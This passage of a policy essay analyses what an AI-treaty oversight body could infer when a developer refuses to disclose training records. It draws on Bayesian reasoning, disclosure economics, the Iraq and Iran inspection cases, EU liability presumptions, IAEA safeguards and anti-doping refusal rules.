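The body could also count the same evidence twice. If the 20 per cent starting estimate already reflects the electricity records and the tip about the cabling, the body cannot use them again as independent evidence. It also cannot multiply the ratios for Calder's two refusals. A company that rejects a protected offer would almost certainly have rejected the request for full records, so the first refusal adds practically no information once the body knows about the second.

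The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If only 5 per cent of developers in Calder's position had crossed the threshold, refusing the protected offer would raise the chance to about 30 per cent, well short of 67. When there is little initial suspicion, most refusals come from innocent parties, which is a good reason for arbitrators to want supporting evidence before they draw an inference, as Sharpe proposed.

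### Why silence might mean the worst

The worked example used fixed refusal rates. In practice, developers would decide whether to refuse partly by guessing what the body would infer from a refusal. Economists have studied this kind of guessing since 1981, when Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* appeared. In one of Milgrom's examples, a salesman chooses how much of what he knows about a product to tell buyers, who assume that anything he leaves out is bad.

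The argument is usually called unravelling. We can apply it here by imagining developers spread evenly along a scale of capability from 0 to 1. Each knows its own capability and can prove it without losing anything, but cannot forge the proof. Each wants the body to think its capability is as low as possible.

If every developer stays silent, the body can only assume the average capability, 0.5. A developer at 0.3 is then better off proving it, and so is everyone else below 0.5. Once they do, the developers that remain silent lie between 0.5 and 1, so the body raises its estimate of them to 0.75. Those between 0.5 and 0.75 now want to prove their capability too, which raises the estimate for the rest to 0.875, and so on. The process stops only when the body assumes that any silent developer has a capability of 1. If the threshold is 0.9, the body can safely treat every silent developer as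 having crossed it.

This is the best theoretical case for a strict rule on refusals, and it is attractive because innocent developers clear themselves without compulsion. It also makes the strong assumptions that disclosure is free, that the developer has the evidence, and that everyone knows developers want to look weak rather than strong.

The evidence must also be hard to forge. If guilty developers can produce convincing false logs, they will hand those over, and the developers that still refuse may be mostly honest ones with real secrets. If 40 per cent of guilty developers and 60 per cent of innocent ones refuse, a refusal lowers the chance of a violation from 20 per cent to about 14.

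### When disclosure has a price

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument. Accountants often think of this cost as the business a company loses when competitors learn what it has told its shareholders. Calder has the same worry about disclosing its engineering methods.

Suppose that disclosure in this example also harms the developer by an amount *c*, measured on the same scale as capability, so that a *c* of 0.1 hurts it as much as a rise of 0.1 in the body's estimate of its capability. A developer with capability *x* then bears a total harm of *x* + *c* if it discloses, and if it stays silent, the harm equals whatever capability the body assumes silent developers have.

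Disclosure is most attractive to the developers with the lowest capability, so there will be a cutoff, *t*, with developers below it disclosing and those above it staying silent. The silent ones are spread evenly between *t* and 1, and the body's estimate of them is the midpoint, (1 + *t*) ÷ 2. A developer exactly at the cutoff must find the two choices equally bad:

*t* + *c* = (1 + *t*) ÷ 2

Solving this gives *t* = 1 − 2*c*. Developers above 1 − 2*c* stay silent, and if *c* is 0.5 or more, everybody does.

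With a threshold at 0.9, one developer in ten has crossed it. What silence implies then depends on the cost.

| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | Innocent developers who stay silent | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a silent developer crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Those above 0.9 | None | No limit | 100% |
| 0.1 | Those above 0.8 | 11% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.3 | Those above 0.4 | 56% | 1.8 | 17% |
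| 0.5 or more | Everyone | 100% | 1 | 10% |

At a disclosure cost of 0.1, half the silent developers are innocent, but their capabilities all lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so the body would be right to think them close to the threshold. At 0.3, its suspicion would extend to developers with less than half the threshold capability. At 0.5, the probability that a silent developer is over the threshold is still the original 10 per cent, so an adverse inference would have no factual basis.

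The 0.1 and 0.3 rows give likelihood ratios close to the ones I made up for the protected offer and the full records. Protected disclosure lowers *c*, and the model shows why that makes a refusal more informative. But the body may not know *c* for a particular company, and the company has a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

The model also assumes that developers care about every rise in the body's estimate of their guilt. Under an agreement with a single threshold, an innocent developer might care only about avoiding a trigger finding. Suppose such a finding would cost Calder $1 billion, showing its records would cost $300 million, and a silent developer's chance of a finding equals the body's estimate that it is guilty. Guilty developers stay silent, since their records would convict them. If innocent developers generally stay silent too, the estimate for a silent developer remains at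 the original 10 per cent. Silence then costs an innocent Calder $100 million on average, less than the $300 million cost of disclosure, so it stays silent. But if innocent developers generally disclose, the body is almost certain that a silent developer is guilty. Silence would then cost Calder nearly $1 billion, so it discloses.

Either pattern can persist with the same companies and the same secrets. How much a refusal proves would therefore depend partly on what developers expect the body to infer from it. A body that announced its approach in advance would have better grounds for an inference than one that took the first company to refuse by surprise. If disclosure cost more than $1 billion, Calder would refuse even if it were innocent, whatever the body had announced.

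### When the evidence may not exist

Unravelling can fail even when disclosure costs the company nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company later earns. He argued that shareholders cannot be sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager who withholds bad news can be mistaken for one who has no news.

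Suppressed evidence is harder to infer from silence if disclosure is free again for the developers on the scale from 0 to 1, but one in ten has no evidence about its own capability and cannot prove that it has none. These developers are also silent, and their capabilities are spread across the whole scale, so they lower the body's estimate of silent developers' capability. This makes silence more attractive to developers with something to hide. The cutoff above which developers with evidence stay silent is now about 0.76, and the chance that a silent developer has crossed 0.9 is only 32 per cent. If one in five lacks the evidence, the chance is 22 per cent.

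None of this helps Calder, which admits that it has the job records. It would matter much more under a capability threshold, because a developer may never have tested whether its model can help a novice build a weapon. It might even avoid the test so that it has nothing to disclose. An agreement could require the tests and specify how long developers must keep the results. A developer that claimed to have no such evidence would then be admitting that it had broken one of those requirements.

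### States that hide weakness

Governments have refused weapons inspections for reasons that had little to do with cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes many failed negotiations to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm itself secretly and another wants to prevent this. For an arms control deal to work, inspections must be intrusive enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats, but must not reveal so much that the second state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Sometimes even the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating is more than the inspected state can safely allow. No deal is then possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.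 Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Given that result, the body judging a refusal should ask what other secrets an inspector would see while getting the answer. Coe and Vaynman expect more such secrets at military sites than at civilian ones, and more in closed countries than in countries with a free press. A refusal by a commercial data centre that serves only ordinary customers would therefore be stronger evidence against it than a refusal by one that also works for an army.

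Britain, for example, refused arms inspections between the world wars to hide how few weapons it had. A diplomat who took the refusal as a sign of secret rearmament would have been wrong. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British promise of help against Germany.

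An AI company could be in a similar position if it has told investors that its next model is far ahead of its rivals', when its training runs have been small and disappointing. The records would show that it had not crossed the threshold, but they might also ruin it. This violates an assumption of the unravelling argument, because the company wants the body to think its capability is low and everyone else to think it is high. The body would solve this problem by keeping its finding confidential rather than publishing it.

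*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) analyses a weak country that refuses inspections so that its enemies will think it might be armed, a strategy the paper describes with the borrowed phrase "deterrence by doubt". In the model, a small power may have acquired advanced weapons, and a big power has to decide whether to attack. Inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, so neither error nor expense can explain a refusal.

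An unarmed country refuses because some leaders of the big power would attack if they knew it was defenceless. An armed country may refuse too, even though proof of its weapons might deter an attack, because the big power may take a display of weapons as a sign that the country's leader would share them with terrorists, and attack for that reason. If all countries refuse, armed and unarmed, the likelihood ratio is 1. Baliga and Sjöström find a second stable outcome in the same model, in which the country's capabilities always come to light. As with Calder's $300 million, the same circumstances can support openness or secrecy, depending on what each side expects.

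They also warn that forcing inspections on everybody may lead a weak country to arm itself before inspectors expose its weakness. If it could hide that weakness, it would have less reason to buy weapons. A government might speed up its AI programme for the same reason if an international body was about to reveal how far behind it was.

These theories are about armies and may not fully apply to AI developers. War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to AI but calls the analogy methodological rather than strategic. Some arms agreements depend partly on each side accepting that the other can hurt it. That acceptance may be missing from an AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly. If so, guilty developers would have more to gain by refusing than most weapons programmes did, but innocent developers would still have their own reasons to refuse.

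### Iraq and Resolution 1441

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much harm can come from reading too much into obstruction. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to let inspectors verify this. Iraq repeatedly blocked the inspectors, and inspections stopped in December 1998.

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)* gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to declare its weapons programmes in full. It also had to give inspectors immediate access to any place they wanted to see, including Saddam Hussein's palaces, and let them interview anyone in private. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" a failure to cooperate would be a further "material breach". The inspectors were to report any interference to the Council, which would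 then meet to consider its response. The resolution also repeated the Council's earlier warning of "serious consequences".

The resolution made Iraq's failure to cooperate a breach in itself, much as Article 38 does at the European Court of Human Rights, so the Council could condemn the obstruction without inferring that Iraq had weapons. But whether Iraq had obstructed and whether it had weapons soon became hard to separate. In *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), the US Justice Department advised on 7 December that false statements or omissions would be enough by themselves for a breach, despite the "and" in paragraph 4. A later American and British draft resolution, which CBS News published, cited both the faults in Iraq's declaration and its lack of cooperation. A declaration that lists no weapons is false only if there are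 weapons, so anyone who relied on the claim that it was false had to know what Iraq possessed.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and could build a nuclear device by the end of the decade. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and saw no credible sign that production had resumed. Saddam had wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

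So why did Iraq obstruct the inspectors for so long, when it had so little to hide? There are several explanations.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, think that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Special Security Office both hid Iraq's weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. To check that the programmes had ended, inspectors would have had to question his bodyguards and walk through the palaces where he lived. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

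A better-known explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies to think he might still have the weapons. RFE/RL reported that Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, told Congress in 2004 that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt. Coe and Vaynman answer that Koblentz found no evidence for the Iran theory and ample evidence against it. Their own explanation better predicts *which* visits Iraq blocked, but it does not rule out that Saddam also found the doubt convenient.

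Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, puts more weight on Iraq's past cheating. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), she argues that each new admission about the regime's old programmes made it less likely that sanctions would end, but so did continued denial. The regime's leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials. According to a Belfer Center summary of her research, those officials behaved as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

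All of these explanations make obstruction likely whether or not Iraq had weapons. In the simple unravelling story, an innocent party that discloses is promptly cleared, but on Braut-Hegghammer's explanation Iraq had little reason to expect that. Refusing also carried little risk for years. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), blocking inspectors for an hour or two risked only continued sanctions and very limited military strikes. If the body wants innocent developers to cooperate, it has to clear them when the records support them.

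### What the inquiries found

Analysts in Washington came to assume that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it had weapons. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, the American body that investigated the intelligence failure, called the agencies' assessments "all wrong". It found their suspicion reasonable given Iraq's history, but said that over time it "hardened into a presumption". Analysts in effect shifted the burden of proof and required evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

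The worst part was how some analysts treated evidence against their view. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. The commission complained that the analysts had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove.

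The likelihood ratio shows why this was wrong. If finding weapons would have made it more likely that Iraq had them, then searching and finding nothing must make it less likely. Skilled hiding weakens this effect but cannot reverse it. Suppose analysts put the chance of hidden weapons at 70 per cent, and thought a search would miss them 70 per cent of the time. One empty search should have lowered their estimate to 62 per cent, and five independent ones to 28 per cent. The searches might not have been independent, since any number of searches elsewhere would miss weapons kept in one good hiding place, but the estimate should still have fallen.

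In Britain, confidence that Iraq had the weapons apparently did not fall much. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, described an "ingrained belief" in the government and the intelligence services that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons and was successfully concealing them. The belief remained influential even though inspectors made no significant finds in the months before the war. Chilcot also criticised intelligence chiefs for failing to consider that Iraq might no longer have the weapons, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). Anyone who ignores that possibility can't calculate a likelihood ratio, because the calculation requires an estimate of how Iraq would behave if it had no weapons.

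A bad inference from obstruction doesn't explain the whole failure. Nearly all the intelligence on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. But his stories got less scrutiny than they deserved because they matched what CIA analysts already believed.

### The reply from Iraq's past

Defenders of the agencies reply that Iraq had successfully hidden weapons before. In November 1990 American analysts had detected no coordinated nuclear weapons programme and thought Iraq unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a programme "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". Iraq then concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. In 2002 other countries' intelligence services also believed Iraq had weapons.

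This is a strong reply, and the WMD Commission accepted part of it. An analyst who treated Iraq's obstruction as harmless in the early 1990s would have been badly wrong. Iraq's record was a good reason to start with a high estimate.

Iraq's history was not a reason to read more into each new refusal. Iraq had obstructed inspectors when it had something to hide and kept doing so when it had almost nothing, which suggests a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose that analysts judged the chance of hidden weapons to be 70 per cent from Iraq's history alone, and that a regime like Saddam's would obstruct inspectors 90 per cent of the time if it had weapons and 80 per cent if it did not. The obstruction would then raise the chance only to 72 per cent. Analysts who cited it as further confirmation were mostly counting their existing opinion of Saddam twice.

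The same would be true of a developer with a bad record. If Calder had broken the agreement before, the body could reasonably start above 20 per cent. But if Calder also habitually refused every regulator's request, even those about legal conduct, one more refusal would add little evidence.

Iraq also shows how a protected offer can fail. Coe and Vaynman suggest an independent monitor that would look at everything and report only whether a state had complied. They add that this works only if both sides trust the monitor, and that American intelligence had reportedly penetrated the UN's inspection teams. Saddam had reason to think his enemies would see whatever the inspectors saw. In the worked example, refusing the protected offer was strong evidence because only 10 per cent of innocent developers refused it. If the expert had once passed a company's secrets to a rival government, and 40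 per cent of innocent developers refused as a result, a refusal would raise the chance of a violation from 20 per cent only to 33 per cent.

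## Presumptions, default findings and penalties for refusal

Iraq obstructed inspectors both when it had weapons and when it had almost none, so its obstruction was little evidence of whether it had weapons. A body overseeing an AI agreement could often face a refusal that it can neither ignore nor confidently interpret. Lawmakers in other fields have dealt with this situation by writing rules that attach a consequence to a refusal, whatever the missing evidence contains.

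A *presumption* requires a decision-maker to accept one fact as true once somebody has shown another, usually until the other side rebuts it. A *default finding* states that the body could not verify compliance, and it has consequences even though nobody has decided what happened. A *penalty for refusal* makes the refusal itself an offence. Under the facts-available rule in trade law, by contrast, the investigator replaces the missing evidence with other information. Each rule would lead to a different announcement about Calder.

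| Rule | What the body would announce | What it would have to establish first |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | Calder probably crossed the threshold | Supporting evidence, and a refusal that innocent developers would seldom make |
| Presumption | Calder crossed the threshold, unless it proves otherwise | Whatever fact the agreement names as the trigger, such as disobeying an order |
| Default finding | The body cannot tell whether Calder crossed the threshold | That the evidence leaves the question open |
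| Penalty for refusal | Calder broke its duty to produce records | A valid request and no accepted excuse |

### Presuming a defect

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation when a defective product injures them, damages their property or destroys their data. Software counts as a product, and the rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

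Suppose an AI system that controls a family's heating overheats the boiler and starts a fire. The family would normally have to prove that the system was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They probably cannot prove the defect without the manufacturer's test records. Under Article 9, a court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the family has shown enough to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court must also consider trade secrets and can take measures to keep them confidential. If the manufacturer still withholds the evidence, Article 10(2) requires the court to presume that the system was defective. The manufacturer may try to rebut that presumption.

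Under Article 10(3), courts presume causation when the defect has been established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The directive leaves open whether a presumed defect counts as an established one. If it does, a single refusal to disclose evidence could let a claimant with only a plausible claim win on everything except the amount of the damage.

The main advantage of a presumption over an adverse inference is predictability. A WTO panel may choose whether to infer anything from a refusal, but a court applying Article 10(2) has no such choice, so a company knows the consequence before it refuses. This should encourage innocent developers to disclose.

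A presumption also avoids the difficulty of inferring an amount from a refusal. An agreement could require the body to presume, after a refusal, that a run exceeded 10²⁴ operations.

The presumption makes findings less accurate, because the court must presume the defect even if the judge suspects that the manufacturer had an innocent reason for refusing. In the worked example of 100 developers, a presumption triggered by refusing the full records would catch 48 innocent developers and 18 guilty ones. A presumption triggered only by refusing the protected offer would catch 8 innocent developers and 16 guilty ones. The European rule is closer to the second version, because the court narrows the order and protects trade secrets before the manufacturer has to choose whether to comply. Innocent developers could still rebut the presumption with other evidence.

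The law firm CMS calls the presumption a departure from current law and expects that manufacturers may be tempted to disclose evidence in bulk, a sensible precaution for them that would burden everyone else. Article 9(6) partly addresses this by letting a court require evidence in an accessible and understandable form. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, or a developer could comply by delivering millions of lines of unlabelled logs.

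In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. Under Article 3(5), if a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

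The abandoned rule better matched the presumption to the evidence withheld. A claimant who was refused testing records would have gained a presumption about testing, whereas under the Product Liability Directive a failure to disclose relevant evidence leads to a presumption that the product was defective. Likewise, if Calder withheld job records requested to find its longest run, the requesting body should be able to presume only that the run was too long, not that Calder had hidden chips or ignored a security rule. Article 3(5) would also have covered evidence that a defendant destroyed despite a court order to preserve it, which a rule limited to refusals could miss.

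### Evidence that only the developer can reach

A presumption that applies only when a developer disobeys a disclosure order does not help a claimant who never obtains one. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng examine American and Canadian lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and find that many end before a court considers the merits. The claimant must know more about the system to justify a request for evidence, but cannot learn more without that evidence. They call this the "privatization of proof", because authority over the case passes from the court to whichever company controls the evidence.

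Two American cases about TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA from crime scenes, show how much the outcome depends on the judge. In 2015 a California court denied a defendant access to the program's source code, partly because published studies had already tested it. In 2021 a New Jersey court ordered access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies. The defence could also point to a similar program whose code contained a choice that nobody could have found from the published method. That choice later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

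Companies usually have better access to models, data, documents and logs. Cen and colleagues add that companies have more expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure, which matter just as much. When the *New York Times* and other newspapers sued OpenAI over its training data, the company gave them two virtual machines on which to search it. The newspapers had spent more than 150 hours on the work when their programs and search results were deleted from one of the machines. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the system.

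OpenAI had not refused access, so a rule about refusals would not have helped the newspapers. If Calder let an expert into its data centre, the expert would also depend on Calder's staff to find the right logs and keep the system running. The agreement would need to specify how much practical help a developer must give and when poor help counts as a refusal.

The three researchers propose a test for deciding what access to order. The court first asks whether the claimant can prove the claim with what it has, and whether it could do so with the developer's level of access. If the claimant could prove the claim only with more access, the court compares the benefit of that access with the expected financial risk to the developer. The benefit is measured by what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access alone. The ratio of benefit to risk must be at least as high as for the minimum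 access needed to support the claim.

Suppose that reconstructing Calder's full job records would cost the body $40 million, while disclosing them would expose Calder to an expected loss of $100 million, giving a ratio of 0.4. Finding out by other means whether any model had received more than 10²⁴ operations might cost $30 million, while a protected answer would expose Calder to a loss of $2 million, giving a ratio of 15. The body could therefore demand the answer but not the full records. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. The test also has no obvious way to account for risks that nobody can express in money, such as the leak of a method for attacking hospitals.

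In the last step, the developer can offer another kind of access that would provide equally strong evidence. Cen and colleagues would also let it accept an adverse inference to keep its secrets. This could work well in a claim for damages, because the claimant mainly wants to win. But other governments would want to know what Calder had trained, and they wouldn't learn that from a concession. A developer hiding something worse than the alleged breach might also prefer an adverse inference to disclosure.

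### A presumption that needs no refusal

French senators have tried to solve the problem of access to evidence with a presumption that does not depend on a developer's refusal to disclose. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) applies to civil disputes over copyright and related rights. If a clue about an AI system's development, deployment or output makes it plausible that the provider used a protected work, the court presumes that it did unless the provider proves otherwise.

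The Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), an opinion from the French state's chief legal adviser, found no constitutional objection to presuming that an AI provider used a work when there is a clue that it did. It justified the presumption on the grounds that only the provider knows what went into its model. A single clue could be enough, such as an answer the system generated, an expert's analysis, a scientific article or a fact that emerged in a foreign lawsuit. The presumption covers only use of the work, so a judge would still have to decide whether that use was lawful, for instance under the European exception for text and data mining. A provider could rebut the presumption with the help of a court-ordered expert, with its trade secrets protected.

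Critics in the National Assembly, the lower house, thought this too easy to trigger. Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N°AC15*, proposed requiring several serious clues that supported the same conclusion. Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N°AC9*, wanted to exempt any provider that met the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, but the committee rejected this. The bill's sponsors consider those duties too weak to let authors enforce their rights. An exemption for good record-keeping would make more sense under an AI agreement whose records could settle a dispute.

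Journal du Net's opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) overstates the difficulty for providers when it objects that they would have to prove a negative, which it considers impossible. In the newspapers' case against OpenAI, the court appears to have settled on a search of the training data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. Finding nothing would be decent evidence that the articles were absent, although the search could miss paraphrased copies and would be worthless if the company had left out part of the data.

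Calder would find it easier to prove that it had made no run above the limit. If reliable customer invoices accounted for more than about 71 per cent of its computing, the rest would be too little for such a run, and Calder could rebut the presumption without showing anyone its job records.

But a rule on the French model would put Calder in this position before it had refused anything. The power records and the tip about the cabling might be a sufficient clue, even though they are ambiguous. The body could get around the problem of access, but many innocent operators would have to defend themselves.

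The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed it on 8 April 2026, but the Assembly did not get to it in June (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale*, 2026). On 18 November the Assembly's culture committee adopted a compromise amendment (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but again ran out of time (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

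### When inspectors cannot verify

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s. Under paragraph 19, if the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has not diverted any material, its 35-member Board of Governors may report the state to the UN Security Council and, where applicable, suspend technical assistance.

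This puts the risk of uncertainty on the inspected state. If the Board had to prove diversion, a state could win by leaving the question open, as Calder can if the body bears the burden of proof. Under paragraph 19, leaving it open exposes the state to action. The Board must still take account of how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

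A default finding is also easier to defend than an adverse inference, because it can be correct even if the state is innocent. If the body announced today that it cannot verify Calder's compliance, no later discovery would prove that statement wrong.

A finding that the body was unable to verify compliance treats very different cases alike. In the worked example, the chance that a developer had crossed the threshold was 27 per cent after it refused to provide its full records, but 92 per cent when there was other evidence and it had also refused a protected offer. The body could announce the same finding in both cases, and a government reading it would not know which kind of case it was.

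Fisher and Mayhew, in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*, warn against treating an inability to verify as non-compliance. For example, inspectors may be unable to reach a nuclear plant in a war zone even though the country's government has done nothing wrong. The first draft of paragraph 19 mentioned compliance, but the negotiators removed the reference, which left the agency's director general and the Board some discretion over what to treat as a deliberate violation.

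The same negotiators excluded paragraph 19 from the agreement's arbitration procedure, so a state cannot ask arbitrators to overturn the Board's finding. That might be acceptable when the only consequence is a report. A developer whose chips had to stay off for months would have a stronger claim to an appeal.

By 2022 the IAEA's Board had reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Not all had resisted inspection. Romania's new government asked for an inspection in 1992 because it suspected the overthrown government of hiding plutonium work, and the Board reported the case only for information. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 after inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations. The title of the *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* lists North Korea's non-compliance and the agency's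 inability to verify non-diversion as separate matters.

### Syria and Iran

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. Syria said it was a military site with no nuclear purpose, cleared the ruins and put up a new building. It let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit once, in June 2008, and then refused their requests to return. The inspectors had found uranium particles that did not match Syria's declared stocks. They also had satellite images, information about the building's design and records of Syria's purchases. In May 2011 the agency's director general concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor.

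Fisher and Mayhew include Syria among the cases in which the agency could not verify non-diversion. In June 2011 the Board went further and formally found Syria in non-compliance for building a reactor without declaring it and failing to provide its design. Syria's obstruction was part of the background, but the finding rested on the physical evidence. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council, where Russia and China opposed any action, and the Council took none.

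Iran's case is closer to Calder's. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and the IAEA wanted to know where the traces came from and where any remaining material was. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA's Board adopted on 12 June 2025, recalls five earlier resolutions since 2020 that called on Iran to cooperate. UN Geneva (2025) reports that 19 members voted for the 2025 resolution, three voted against and 11 abstained.

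The Board held that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities were themselves non-compliance. It had not declared Iran in breach for almost twenty years (Deccan Herald, 2025). Separately, the Board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any.

The resolution therefore combines a penalty rule with a default finding, and neither depends on an inference about what Iran was hiding. The Board might have repeated the mistake over Iraq if it had claimed to know what Iran had done with the material, but making no finding would have let Iran benefit from five years of poor answers.

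Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Rumours of an attack were already circulating before the vote, so the vote probably did not cause it. But the Board's restraint did not limit other governments. States that had already decided Iran was dangerous could cite the finding in support, whatever its exact terms. A default finding about Calder would carry the same risk under an agreement that let governments use force on undefined "credible evidence".

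The attacks also made verification much harder. Israeli and American bombs destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but much of the enriched uranium probably survived, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). By June 2026 Iran still had not accounted for it or let inspectors back into the bombed sites. In November 2025 the Board had urged Iran to provide the information, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections at those sites would resume, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

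In another resolution, the IAEA (2026) deeply regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance in twelve months and repeated that the agency was unable to verify non-diversion. The wording was almost the same as in 2025, but the reasons had changed. Iran was still refusing access, and some of what inspectors needed to see was now under rubble, as in Fisher and Mayhew's example of the war zone. If an AI agreement uses default findings, the body that issues them should have to state why it could not verify compliance and what the developer could do to have the finding lifted.

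The consequences should also be ones that an innocent developer could bear and reverse, which rules out a missile strike. Scher and colleagues' draft comes close to a default rule of this kind. It requires operators to switch off chips when the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use. An innocent Calder would lose income while its chips were off, but it could switch them back on by accepting the protected offer.

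### The refused sample

Sport has perhaps the best-known rule that makes refusal an offence. Under Article 2.3 of the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete commits a violation by evading a test, or by refusing or failing to give a sample without "compelling justification" after being notified. Nobody has to show that the sample would have contained a banned drug. The usual ban is four years, the same as for deliberate doping with a substance such as an anabolic steroid. A shorter ban for refusal would give athletes who had taken steroids a reason to refuse.

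In April 2013 the Serbian tennis player Viktor Troicki gave a urine sample at a tournament in Monte Carlo but would not give blood, saying he felt unwell. He gave blood the next day, and both samples were negative. A tribunal still banned him for 18 months. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later reduced the ban to 12 months because of a misunderstanding between Troicki and the official who had asked for the sample. The court emphasised that nobody had suggested he was trying to hide a drug.

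The negative tests would have left little basis for an adverse inference against Troicki, but he was still liable for the offence of refusing the test. That was harsh on him, but some substances disappear from the blood quickly, so a clean sample on Tuesday does not show that the athlete was clean on Monday. Calder's job records could likewise change between the body's request and a late offer to produce them, and the body might not be able to tell unless Calder had already sent it the records' digital fingerprints.

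The Code also uses adverse inferences, but for testimony. Under Article 3.2.5, a panel may draw one against an athlete who refuses to attend a hearing and answer questions. The panel can weigh that refusal alongside laboratory results and other testimony, but when an athlete refuses the test itself, there may be no other evidence to consider.

Sports officials can accept never learning what was in the sample, because banning the athlete already protects the competition. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because if the body only punished Calder for refusing, a forbidden model might still exist and other governments would know no more about it.

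### Fines under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains similar offences for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require a provider to supply documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

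Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently fails to supply the information or access, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The same maximum applies to breaking the underlying rules, as in the Anti-Doping Code. But the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which could cost a company much more than the fine. Refusing may therefore still be cheaper than revealing a serious breach.

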